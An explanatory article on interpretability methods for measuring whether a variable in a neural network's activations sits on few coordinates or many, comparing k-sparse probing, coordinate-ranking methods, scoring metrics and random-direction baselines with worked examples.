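# Measuring how concentrated a variable's encoding is across activation coordinates

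## What does it mean for a variable to sit in few coordinates or many?

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and computes with them to produce an output. Each list is an activation vector, and each number in it is a coordinate. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, can often recover facts about the input from these vectors, such as the tense of a verb or whether a passage of text is Python code. Sometimes a single coordinate is enough to recover the fact. In other cases the fact is spread over hundreds of coordinates, none of which is much use alone. The difference matters in practice because a person can monitor or edit one number far more easily than a pattern across a thousand. Researchers have several measures of this spread, which can disagree about the same network, largely because they do not all measure the same thing.

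### Vectors, neurons and axes

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps one running vector per token, called the residual stream. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the stream as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back. For example, a stream with only four coordinates might hold (0.5, 2.0, −1.0, 0.3) at the word "walked". If an attention layer, the kind that moves information between tokens, adds (0, 1.0, 0, −0.3), the stream becomes (0.5, 3.0, −1.0, 0). Real streams have hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

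The other kind of layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one token at a time and has an internal vector whose coordinates are called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates and passes it through a nonlinear function. With weights (0, 1, 1, 0), the sum for "walked" is 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so the neuron's value would be 2.0.

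The four numbers that describe a vector depend on the choice of axes, called a basis. The computer stores the network's weights and activations in the native basis, but other axes describe the same vector equally well. Turning the second and third axes of the example by 45 degrees changes (0.5, 3.0, −1.0, 0) to (0.5, 2.83, 1.41, 0). The vector's length is still 3.20, and angles between vectors also stay the same. A random rotation turns all the axes at once by switching to a randomly drawn orthonormal basis (axes of unit length at right angles to one another).

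Whether the native axes deserve attention depends on the part of the network. A basis is privileged if the architecture or the training treats it differently from a random rotation of it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains that MLP neurons have a privileged basis because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Layers read from and write to the residual stream through matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream and undo the rotation inside every matrix without changing the function the network computes. The residual stream's axes are therefore arbitrary in principle, though training seems to favour the native ones to some extent.

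### Variables and probes

A variable is a labelled property of the input or the computation whose value someone tries to read from the activations. Verb tense is an example. Suppose past-tense verbs have an average activation of (0.5, 3.0, −1.0, 0) and present-tense verbs have an average of (0.5, 1.0, −1.0, 0). The difference between the averages, (0, 2.0, 0, 0), is the variable direction, the vector along which activations shift when the tense changes. The whole shift falls on one coordinate. In the rotated axes, the same shift is (0, 1.41, 1.41, 0), with half of its squared length on each of two coordinates, although the network and the information it encodes about tense are unchanged.

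A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the variable from the activations. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and predicts from the sign of the sum. With weights (0, 1, 0, 0) and constant −2, the average past-tense verb scores +1 and the average present-tense verb −1. A probe with weights (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) gives the same scores in the rotated axes. The choice of axes therefore doesn't matter for a dense probe, which may use every coordinate, but it does for a *k*-sparse probe, which may use at most *k* of them. With *k* = 1, the sparse probe would capture the full shift in the original axes but only part of it in the rotated ones.

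Sampling error in class averages affects measurements of concentration more than it affects classification. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) computed differences of averages for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts from synthetic stories, using language models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. With eight stories per side, the vectors separated unseen stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But two vectors for the same concept, each computed from a different eight stories per side, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means identical directions. Vectors computed from the two halves of the full set of 1,000 stories per side had a cosine of at least 0.994. Sampling error tends to affect every coordinate, so a direction estimated from too little data usually looks more spread out than it is.

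### Coordinates and directions

People tend to use words like "sparse" and "distributed" without distinguishing the number of coordinates that carry a variable in a given basis from the number of directions the variable occupies, which doesn't depend on the basis.

The tense example answers "one coordinate" in the first basis and "two coordinates" in the second. Its number of directions is one in both, since two averages always lie on a single line. A variable with more values can occupy more directions. The averages for the seven days of the week could span as many as six dimensions, and no rotation alters that number. (This way of counting looks only at averages. A variable that changed the scatter of the activations and left their average alone would escape it.)

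A variable with seven values need not take up six directions, however. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) identified circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and a circle needs only two dimensions. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, ran the model Llama-3.1-8B on prompts that named a clock time and a day. They then computed the principal components of the activations, which are the directions of greatest variance in descending order. Clock time lay mostly along the first component. The weekdays formed a ring in the plane of the second and third components, where differences between days made up 96% of the variance. Each principal component can mix all the coordinates, so there is no particular reason to expect such a plane to line up with a few coordinate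 axes.

The opposite arrangement, several directions on a few coordinates, is what a programmer would write by hand. Each weekday gets its own coordinate, set to 1 on that day and 0 otherwise. This one-hot code uses seven coordinates and all six directions.

A variable with a single direction can sit in one coordinate or spread across many. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives a trained example of the first case. It describes models trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero, one of which closes strings with the correct quotation mark. Its first MLP layer writes to a "quote detector" channel and a "quote type classifier" channel of the residual stream, each of which is one coordinate, and a later attention layer reads both. The concept vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues are also single directions, since each is a difference of two averages,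 but the procedure does not favour few coordinates. A direction unrelated to the axes of a *d*-dimensional space has a component of roughly 1/√*d* of its length along each axis, which is under 4% when *d* is 768.

| | Few coordinates | Many coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| **One direction** | The quote detector of a weight-sparse transformer, on one residual-stream coordinate | A concept vector such as honesty versus deception, to the extent that it ignores the native axes |
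| **Several directions** | The day of the week in a one-hot code: six directions on seven coordinates | The day of the week in Llama-3.1-8B: a plane with no evident tie to the axes |

A variable encoded on one coordinate may share that coordinate with other variables. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues call superposition. One of their toy networks stores five features in two dimensions, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. At most one of those directions can line up with an axis, and if one does, the other four also have nonzero components on that coordinate.

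### Statistics that name no variable

Some measures in this literature describe the activation as a whole. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) treats the entries of one activation vector as samples from a distribution and computes their kurtosis, the fourth moment divided by the squared second moment. Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian and higher when a few entries are extreme. The calculation uses no labels, so a high value shows that something stands out along the native axes but doesn't identify it. Counts of "effective dimensions" often describe the whole activation too, and don't measure how many dimensions a particular variable uses. For example, *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports that confining every layer to the directions of the output vocabulary cut a small transformer's working space from about twenty-five effective dimensions to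 fourteen, while its scores on standard language tests stayed in the normal range.

A network's activations can occupy many more dimensions than the network uses to encode any one variable. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained transformers on data with five independent hidden factors, each of which should take up two dimensions. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the trained residual stream, close to the predicted total of ten. Using eleven as a measure of how widely the network spreads a single factor would overstate the spread by more than a factor of five.

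### Concentration by construction

Nobody knows the true answer to either question beforehand for an ordinary trained model, so it is hard to tell whether a measure works. A few kinds of transformer are built in a way that makes the answer known in advance.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, train transformers under constraints that let software convert them into readable Python code. One constraint is a "disentangled" residual stream, in which each variable gets its own block of coordinates. Each attention head selects which variables it reads and writes its output to a block that no other component writes to. If every variable has *k* possible values in a one-hot code, a model with *L* layers of *H* heads needs (2 + *L* × *H*) × *k* coordinates, where the 2 counts the token and its position. In their smallest example, a model learns to recall which number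 followed a given letter earlier in a sequence. It has two layers with one head each and *k* = 10, so its four variables occupy 40 coordinates.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler of the same name that translates a short program in a language called RASP directly into transformer weights, without training. One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. The compiled model has 14 residual-stream coordinates. Twelve hold the input embeddings, one holds the variable `is_x` (1 if the current token is x, otherwise 0), and one holds the running fraction. On the input "x a c x", the `is_x` coordinate takes the values 1, 0, 0, 1 and the fraction coordinate takes the values 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

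Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) built a related compiler in *ALTA* and wrote out one of its activation vectors entry by entry. A variable `parity` with value 1 occupies two coordinates as (0, 1), and a position index with value 2 occupies three as (0, 0, 1). When parity goes from 0 to 1, the first coordinate falls by 1 and the second rises by 1, so the variable has one direction spread evenly over two coordinates, even though either coordinate alone is enough to determine its value.

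Models like these can serve as positive controls for a measure of concentration because the correct result is known. Randomly rotating the compiled model's residual stream, and correcting its matrices to match, gives a control at the other extreme, where `is_x` spreads over all 14 coordinates but still occupies one direction. The rotation should therefore change a count of coordinates but not a count of directions. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) describes a similar test for a different interpretability measure. It uses Tracr to compile two programs that detect the letter pair "ab" in different ways and agree at all 98 positions tested, and it compares the named directions in the residual stream with 500 random pairs of directions. A tester would not have to write every program from scratch, since *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026)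 describes existing collections of 121 and 86 RASP programs.

In a control, a variable can have its own coordinate and still be readable elsewhere. In the letter-counting model, for example, the input coordinate that marks the token x carries practically the same information as `is_x`. A control based on a Transformer Program should use the final, discrete model, because during training a head may read a blend of several variables, and the choices become discrete only gradually. *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) reports an intermediate model for addition that got 90.50% of complete answers right in its soft form, while the code extracted from it matched the answer digits in only 14.16% of cases.

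Lindner and colleagues call the neat alignment with the axes unrealistic and advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement. They also trained a compression matrix to squeeze the letter-counting model into fewer dimensions, and it did the task about as well with six coordinates as with fourteen. Compressed models are more realistic test cases, but their ground truth is less certain. When they compressed a model that sorts numbers, the encoding of a token's target position apparently changed from a one-hot code, which uses several directions, to a single numerical dimension, with almost no loss of accuracy.

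### Four encodings for comparison

An artificial example with no network in it makes the measures easier to compare. Take activation vectors with 768 coordinates, the width of the residual stream in the smallest GPT-2 model. Every coordinate carries independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A variable has two equally common values, and the average activations for the two values lie a distance of 4 apart, so that

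$$x = \mu_y + \varepsilon, \qquad \mu_1 - \mu_0 = 4u,$$

where $y$ is the variable's value, $\varepsilon$ is the noise and $u$ is a vector of length 1. The four encodings differ only in $u$.

| Encoding | Where the shift goes | Shift on coordinate 1 | Shift on each other coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All on one coordinate | 4 | 0 |
| B | Evenly over all 768 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| C | In a random direction | Typically about 0.14, either sign | Typically about 0.14, either sign |
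| D | Half the squared shift on one coordinate, the rest in a random direction over the other 767 | 2.83 | Typically about 0.10, either sign |

The squared shifts add up to 16 in every row. In D, coordinate 1 accounts for 8 of the 16, so the size of its shift is √8, or about 2.83. Encodings B and C are alike on average, but C's shifts are uneven, and the largest of the 768 will usually be a little under 0.5.

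Each of the four encodings occupies exactly one direction. The best possible dense probe classifies 97.7% of cases correctly for each encoding. It projects the activations onto $u$ and puts its threshold halfway between the two averages, two standard deviations from each. Because the noise has the same spread in every direction, rotating the axes can turn any of the four encodings into any other.

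## How does a probe limited to k coordinates measure concentration?

A dense probe scores the same on encodings A to D, but *k*-sparse probes can distinguish them. For each *k*, one picks the *k* most useful coordinates, which is the hard part, then trains a probe on them and plots its held-out score against *k*. If the curve reaches the dense probe's score at *k* = 1, a single coordinate carries the variable. If it climbs slowly, many coordinates each contribute a little.

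### The search for the best set

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, write the task as an optimisation problem. Among all sets $C$ of at most $k$ coordinates, find the one whose probe gives the highest probability to the correct labels of held-out examples:

$$C^\star = \underset{|C| \le k}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \sum_{n} \log p_C\big(y_n \mid x_{n,C}\big)$$

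Here $x_{n,C}$ is the $n$-th activation vector with only the coordinates in $C$ kept, $y_n$ is the variable's value, and $p_C$ is a probe for that set. Accuracy or another score can replace the log-probability.

Trying every set of *k* coordinates is feasible only for very small *k*. A vector of 768 coordinates has 294,528 pairs and about 75 million triples, but 1.9 × 10²² sets of ten. At a million probes per second, trying all the sets of ten would take about 590 million years. An MLP layer of Pythia 6.9B, the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues probed, has 16,384 neurons and about 4 × 10³⁵ sets of ten. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect a fast method that works in every case.

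In the running example the search is trivial, because the noise is independent and equally strong everywhere. The best *k* coordinates are simply the *k* with the largest shifts. Real activations have correlated noise, and then the value of a coordinate depends on which others the probe can see. Suppose both values of the variable are equally common and the noise is Gaussian with the same covariance for each. The best accuracy available from a set $C$ is then

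$$\text{accuracy}(C) = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\delta_C^{\top}\,\Sigma_C^{-1}\,\delta_C}\right),$$

where $\delta_C$ holds the shifts on the chosen coordinates, $\Sigma_C$ is the covariance of their noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With independent noise of standard deviation 1, the quantity under the root is just the sum of the squared shifts.

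Suppose three coordinates P, Q and R have shifts of 1.5, 1 and 0, and each has noise with standard deviation 1. The noise in P is independent of the noise in Q and R, while the noise in Q and the noise in R have a correlation of 0.9.

| Coordinates allowed | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| P | 77.3% |
| Q | 69.1% |
| R | 50.0% |
| P and Q | 81.6% |
| P and R | 77.3% |
| Q and R | 87.4% |

R alone is useless because its average is the same for both values of the variable. But R tracks most of the noise in Q, so a probe can subtract R from Q to get a much cleaner signal. P is therefore the best single coordinate, while Q and R are the best pair. No ranking of the three coordinates gives the best set at both *k* = 1 and *k* = 2, yet most practical methods rank coordinates.

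### Scoring coordinates one at a time

The method that requires the least computation averages each coordinate for each value of the variable and keeps the *k* coordinates whose averages have the largest absolute differences. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) extends this method to variables with more than two values by adding up the absolute differences over all pairs of values. For example, a coordinate that averages 0 for past tense, 1 for present and 3 for future scores 1 + 3 + 2 = 6.

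Ranking coordinates by the raw difference between class means doesn't account for noise. A coordinate whose mean shifts by 2 with a standard deviation of 10 ranks above one whose mean shifts by 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, though the second separates the classes far better. The F-statistic corrects for this by dividing the variation between classes by the variation within them.

Another option is to rank coordinates by mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the variable that comes from knowing the coordinate's value. Mutual information also detects differences that don't change the averages. If a neuron is near zero for present-tense verbs and strongly positive or strongly negative for past-tense ones, the two averages may match while the mutual information is high. However, a linear probe on that neuron alone couldn't separate the tenses well, so the ranking can favor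 coordinates that are of little use to the probe.

All of these scores are zero for R, because each is computed from one coordinate at a time. For *k* = 2, selecting the top-scoring coordinates gives P and Q. This method can also fill the set with near-copies of one good coordinate, since each copy scores well by itself.

### Ranking by the weights of a larger probe

A dense probe, which is trained on all the coordinates together, can take correlations between them into account. With little regularisation, its weights on P, Q and R are proportional to 1.5, 5.3 and −4.7. Ranking by absolute weight correctly selects Q and R at *k* = 2 but wrongly selects Q at *k* = 1.

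Researchers add an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, to push unneeded weights to zero. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) ranked the coordinates of language models with an elastic net, which combines the L1 penalty with a penalty on the squared weights. The L1 penalty favours a few focused coordinates, while the squared penalty lets correlated coordinates share the weight. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) automated the choice of the two penalties' strengths. For a variable with many values, its procedure takes the coordinates with the largest weights for each value and pools them until the set reaches the desired size.

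A probe's weights are an indirect guide to how useful each coordinate is. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues point out that weights also depend on correlations between coordinates, each coordinate's variance and the strength of the penalty. A coordinate whose values are ten times smaller needs a weight ten times larger to contribute equally to the probe's output. An L1 penalty also tends to keep too many coordinates. *Sparse Classification* (Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys, 2017) compared L1 with exact search on gene-expression data from 1,145 lung cancer patients. The L1 classifier kept 171 of 14,858 genes and exact search kept 50, with an AUROC of about 0.98 for both.

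After ranking the coordinates, researchers usually train a new probe on the top *k*. Keeping the dense probe and setting all the other inputs to zero is quicker, but it leaves the probe with weights suited to inputs it no longer has. The difference in accuracy can be large. Durrani and colleagues got 90.2% part-of-speech accuracy when they kept the top 20% of BERT's 9,984 coordinates (about 2,000) and zeroed the rest, but 95.9% when they retrained a probe on only the top 400.

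Adaptive thresholding, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, starts by training an elastic-net probe on a large set of coordinates. It keeps the coordinates with the largest weights, retrains on those, and repeats with smaller *k* until one coordinate remains. Each probe's weights are fitted jointly on the remaining coordinates, and one pass gives the whole curve. However, a discarded coordinate never returns. In the small example, the method drops P when it goes from three coordinates to two, and it ends with Q.

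### Exact search with cutting planes

For small *k*, an algorithm by Bertsimas and colleagues can find the best set of *k* coordinates and prove that it is the best without trying every set. Gurnee and colleagues use this algorithm and call the method optimal sparse probing. Each set's loss is the lowest regularised training loss that any probe on that set can reach. This loss can be extended to fractional sets, in which a coordinate may be, say, 30% included. The extended loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a plane that touches it at one point lies on or below it everywhere else.

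The algorithm uses these planes to rule out sets it has never tried:

1. Start with a guess, such as the set that an L1 probe selects. Train a probe on it, and compute the cost and its slope with respect to every coordinate.
2. Use the slope to draw the touching plane, which gives a lower bound on the cost of every other set.
3. Find the set of at most *k* coordinates with the lowest bound under all the planes so far, and train a probe on it.
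4. Stop when no set has a bound below the best cost already found. Otherwise add a new plane and continue.

In Bertsimas and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm often found the best set early and spent most of its time proving that no other set was better.

The selected set is "optimal" only in a narrow sense. To keep the computation manageable, Gurnee and colleagues searched only the 50 neurons in each layer with the largest mean differences, which would probably exclude a neuron like R. They also stopped each search after 60 seconds, a limit that searches with larger *k* often reached. The proof concerns regularised loss on the training data, and the set with the lowest training loss may not score best on new data.

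In the paper's comparison, the methods that take more effort score little better than the simpler ones. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged over features and models using the best layer for each.

| Selection method | F1 at *k* = 1 | F1 at *k* = 8 | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
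| L1 probe weights | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

L1 weights are the worst of the informed methods at *k* = 1 and the best at *k* = 8, the same pattern as with P, Q and R. Gurnee and colleagues recommend mean difference for speed, adaptive thresholding for sweeps over many values of *k*, and exact search when a guarantee matters.

Newer solvers could loosen the limits on exact search. *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (Liu, Lodi and Shafiee, 2026) uses branch and bound, which splits the problem by forcing particular coordinates in or out and abandons any branch whose lower bound exceeds the lowest loss found so far. Most of the computation is matrix-vector multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) describes a solver that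 processes many branches at once, with reported speedups of one to two orders of magnitude over processing them one at a time. This solver can also list every set whose loss is close to the minimum. That list would be useful in interpretability because a layer with redundant neurons may have hundreds of sets of five that do almost equally well, in which case the particular five that a search returns mean very little.

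### Greedy search with a probe trained once

Greedy search builds the set one coordinate at a time. It trains a probe on each coordinate alone and keeps the best coordinate, then trains a probe on each remaining coordinate together with those already kept, and repeats until the set has k coordinates. Choosing 50 of 768 coordinates this way requires training 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 probes. That is far fewer than the number of possible sets, but still a lot of training for one variable in one layer.

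Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid the retraining with a Gaussian probe. For each value $v$ of the variable, they fit a normal distribution to the activations, with mean vector $\mu_v$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$, and they classify a new activation by Bayes' rule:

$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_v, \Sigma_v)}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_{v'}, \Sigma_{v'})}$$

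Any subset of the coordinates of a multivariate normal distribution is also normal, with the corresponding entries of $\mu_v$ as its mean and the corresponding rows and columns of $\Sigma_v$ as its covariance. The probe for coordinates 3, 40 and 512 therefore needs only three means and a 3 × 3 block of the covariance for each value, with no further training. Greedy search thus has to evaluate 37,175 probes but fit only one. A Bayesian prior on the means and covariances keeps the covariance estimate from becoming unreliable when there are few examples and many coordinates.

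However, this probe assumes a particular shape for the distribution of activations, and that assumption may be wrong. Because each value has its own covariance, the probe's decision boundary can also be curved, so its curve over *k* isn't strictly comparable with a linear probe's. The search is also still greedy. On P, Q and R it picks P and then Q, reaching 81.6% when 87.4% is possible. Antverg and Belinkov note that the risk of missing the best set grows with *k*, because greedy search examines a smaller fraction of the possible sets.

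Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, drop the Gaussian assumption and train one ordinary classifier to handle missing inputs. At each training step they draw random subsets of coordinates, zero out the coordinates outside each subset, and update the weights. In the simpler version, each coordinate is included independently with its own learned probability. The other version first draws a subset size, with all sizes equally likely, and then a subset of that size, so that the classifier is regularly trained on small subsets. Greedy search then uses the trained classifier without retraining it.

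The second version uses one set of weights for every subset of coordinates, and those weights can't be ideal for all of them. On random subsets of 50 BERT coordinates, it removed 21% of the uncertainty about a variable, averaged over six grammatical variables, while a probe trained separately on each subset removed 36%. The second version's curve will therefore tend to make a variable look more spread out than it is.

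### Accuracy, F1 and normalised mutual information

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, can be misleading when one value is much more common than the others. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that their probe averaged slightly over 65% on the grammatical attributes of Latin, but always guessing the most common value would average 65%.

F1 is for variables with a "yes" class of special interest, such as "this text is French". Precision is the share of the probe's yes answers that are right, and recall is the share of true yes cases that it finds. F1 combines them as

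$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high, but its baseline depends on the data. If a fifth of the examples are yes cases, a probe that always answers yes has a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33.

Normalised mutual information is the share of the uncertainty about the variable that the chosen coordinates remove:

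$$\text{NMI}(C) = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_C)}{H(Y)}$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the variable, which is 1 bit for two equally common values. $H(Y \mid X_C)$ is the entropy that remains once the coordinates in $C$ are known. The usual estimate is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct value on held-out data. An imperfect probe overestimates the remaining entropy, so the result is a lower bound, and it can even be negative if the probe assigns high probability to incorrect values. For Latin, this score was close to zero.

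Adding a coordinate can't lower the true mutual information, but it can lower a probe's estimate of it, because the probe may overfit. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore report the best score from any subset of the coordinates selected so far. This keeps the curve from falling, but it also hides the point at which their probe's estimate starts to fall.

Any score must come from examples that were not used to choose the coordinates. Suppose a variable has no effect on 768 coordinates with independent unit noise, and an experimenter has 100 examples of each value. By chance alone, the largest apparent shift will be nearly 0.5. A probe on the ten coordinates with the largest apparent shifts will score about 74% on those same 200 examples and 50% on new ones. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues fit the probe on one portion of the data, select coordinates on a second and report scores on a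 third. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selects coordinates by mutual information at *k* = 1, 20 and 100, and repeats the selection inside every training fold when it tunes its probes by cross-validation.

### The curve for the four encodings

With independent unit noise, accuracy depends only on the share of the squared shift that falls on the chosen coordinates. The squared shifts add up to 16, so a set with share $s$ has a separation of $4\sqrt{s}$ and an accuracy of $\Phi(2\sqrt{s})$. Using all 768 coordinates gives $s = 1$ and the dense probe's accuracy of 97.7%.

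For A, one coordinate has the full share. For B, every coordinate has 1/768 of it, so ten have 1.3% and the accuracy is $\Phi(0.23)$, or 59%. C is more interesting. The entries of a random direction vary like draws from a normal distribution, and selection picks out the largest. If $p = k/768$ is the fraction of coordinates selected, their expected share is approximately

$$s(p) = p + 2t\,\varphi(t),$$

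where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $t$ is the cutoff that a standard normal variable exceeds in absolute value with probability $p$. For ten coordinates $t$ is 2.48 and $s$ is 10.4%, eight times the share in B, and the accuracy is $\Phi(0.64)$, or 74%. D starts with a share of one half from coordinate 1, which gives $\Phi(1.41)$ = 92.1%, and then gains slowly from the rest.

| Encoding | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 768 |
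|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one coordinate | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| B: even spread | 52.9% | 59.0% | 76.5% | 97.7% |
| C: random direction | 60% | 74% | 92% | 97.7% |
| D: half and half | 92.1% | 93% | 96% | 97.7% |

These figures assume enough data to identify the largest shifts without error. With less data, the values for C and D at small *k* would be somewhat lower, because some coordinates would be selected by chance.

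The choice of score affects how concentrated C seems. With *k* = 10, the probe reaches 76% of the dense probe's accuracy but only 27% of its normalised mutual information (about 0.25 against 0.91). Guessing would give 50%, which accounts for most of the 76%.

### Reducing the curve to one number

Curves for many variables or models are hard to compare by eye, so papers usually summarise them. One common summary is the smallest *k* at which the probe performs nearly as well as the dense probe. Durrani and colleagues add coordinates in steps of 1% until a retrained probe comes within a set margin of the dense probe. For parts of speech in BERT, the probe needed 400 coordinates with a margin of 0.5 percentage points and 250 with a margin of 2. For a harder task, labelling each word's syntactic role in detail, it needed 1,500 and 698 with the same margins.

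Other papers fix *k* and report the probe's score. This is common in work on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that convert an activation vector into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. These numbers, called latents, then serve as the coordinates. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports accuracy with the best one, two and five latents, and with all of them. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports AUROC at *k* = 1 and *k* = 5, averaged over 113 binary variables. A third option is to report the area under the curve of score against *k*, which is equivalent to averaging the score over a range of *k*.

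The four encodings give very different impressions under these summaries:

| Summary | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest *k* for 90% accuracy | 1 | 316 | about 69 | 1 |
| Smallest *k* for 95% of dense accuracy | 1 | 412 | about 108 | about 8 |
| Smallest *k* for 99% of dense accuracy | 1 | 654 | about 287 | about 181 |
| Average accuracy over all *k* | 97.7% | 88.5% | about 95% | about 97% |
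| Average accuracy over *k* = 1, 2, 4, …, 512 | 97.7% | 68% | about 80% | about 94% |

The number of coordinates a probe needs can depend heavily on the threshold. Encoding D needs either 1 coordinate or about 181, because half of its squared shift sits on one coordinate and the other half is spread across almost all of them. Neither number conveys that shape, and at the 90% threshold D is indistinguishable from A. Setting the threshold as a share of the dense probe's accuracy is also misleading for two-valued variables, since guessing already reaches 51% of the dense probe's 97.7% accuracy. Measuring the share of the gain over guessing avoids this second problem.

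A score at fixed *k* doesn't show how many more coordinates the probe would need to match the dense probe. A variable at 80% accuracy with five coordinates might need five more or five hundred. Averaging over variables makes the score even harder to interpret, since 75% could mean that all the variables are moderately concentrated, or that half of them sit on single coordinates while the others are at chance.

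Averaging the probe's score over all *k* puts C and A within about three points of each other, because most values of *k* are in the hundreds, where every reasonable encoding does well. Spacing the values of *k* by doubling gives the small sets more weight and widens the gap between the encodings. The average still depends on the spacing and range of *k*, so averages from papers that use different ranges aren't comparable. It is safest to publish the curve, with the dense probe's score marked on it.

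### A random direction as the baseline

A probe limited to k coordinates can beat chance even when the variable is not concentrated. In Encoding C, the variable's direction has no relation to the axes, yet a probe on ten of the 768 coordinates reaches 74% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. This happens because some coordinates of a random direction are larger than others, and the selection step finds them. Accuracy above chance therefore shows that the selected coordinates carry information about the variable, but not that they have a special role in encoding it. To test for concentration, the probe's accuracy should be compared with its accuracy on a random direction that a dense probe reads equally well.

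D's 93% at *k* = 10 is clear evidence of concentration when compared with that baseline. B's 59% is well below the baseline because B is more evenly spread than a random direction would be.

The baseline depends on the separation between the two averages and the width of the layer. If the averages were 8 apart instead of 4, the dense probe would be almost perfect, and ten coordinates of a random direction would give 90% accuracy. With the original separation of 4 in a layer of 16,384 neurons, ten coordinates would give only 57%. A claim such as "ten neurons suffice for 90% accuracy" is therefore hard to interpret without the layer's width and the dense probe's score.

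The formula for $s(p)$ also assumes equal, independent noise, which real activations don't have. In practice, one can randomly rotate the activations and rerun the entire procedure, including the selection of coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues do something similar in one experiment. They multiply the activations by a random square matrix, take the 100 new coordinates with the largest mean differences, train a one-coordinate probe on each, and average the results over five such matrices.

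In another experiment they project the activations onto *k* random directions and train a probe on those, with no selection. This baseline is easier to beat. Ten random directions capture on average 10/768 of the squared shift, so in the running example the baseline would be about 59%, the same as for B. Encoding C, at 74%, would then look concentrated even though it is a random direction.

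## When does a sparse probe mislead?

The curve of a *k*-sparse probe depends on how the network encodes the variable, the method for ranking coordinates, the classifier and the choice of labels. The last three can make a variable look more or less concentrated than it is. Even an accurate curve describes only what a probe can read from the activations, which isn't always what the network uses.

### Good classifiers with bad rankings

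Researchers often judge a ranking of coordinates by the accuracy of the probe that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov tested this practice by pairing different rankings with different classifiers. They ranked coordinates by the weights of a dense linear probe, by greedy search with the Gaussian probe, and by the difference between class means. They also used the reverse of each ranking and a random order, for seven rankings in total. They then trained a linear and a Gaussian classifier on the top *k* coordinates of each ranking, with *k* up to 150.

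The activations came from two multilingual language models, M-BERT and XLM-R, with 768 coordinates per layer. The probes predicted 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense, gender and number, in nine languages. Few languages have usable data for every attribute, so there were 52 language-attribute pairs. Testing each pair in layers 2, 7 and 12 gave 156 configurations per model.

In almost half of the configurations, all three rankings beat the random order, and the random order beat all three reversed rankings, as one would hope. In the others, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of coordinates. In one group, once *k* was large enough, the Gaussian classifier with a random or even a reversed ranking beat the linear classifier with its own best ranking. In another group, the opposite happened. The Gaussian classifier's accuracy sometimes fell as *k* grew, in some cases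 below the accuracy of always guessing the most common value.

A probe that uses a bad ranking can still score well because the lowest-ranked coordinates often carry information too. In encoding B, every coordinate has the same shift, so the ranking makes no difference and the better classifier scores higher. The Gaussian classifier can also use differences in the coordinates' variances and correlations from one attribute value to another, but it fails when the activations are far from Gaussian.

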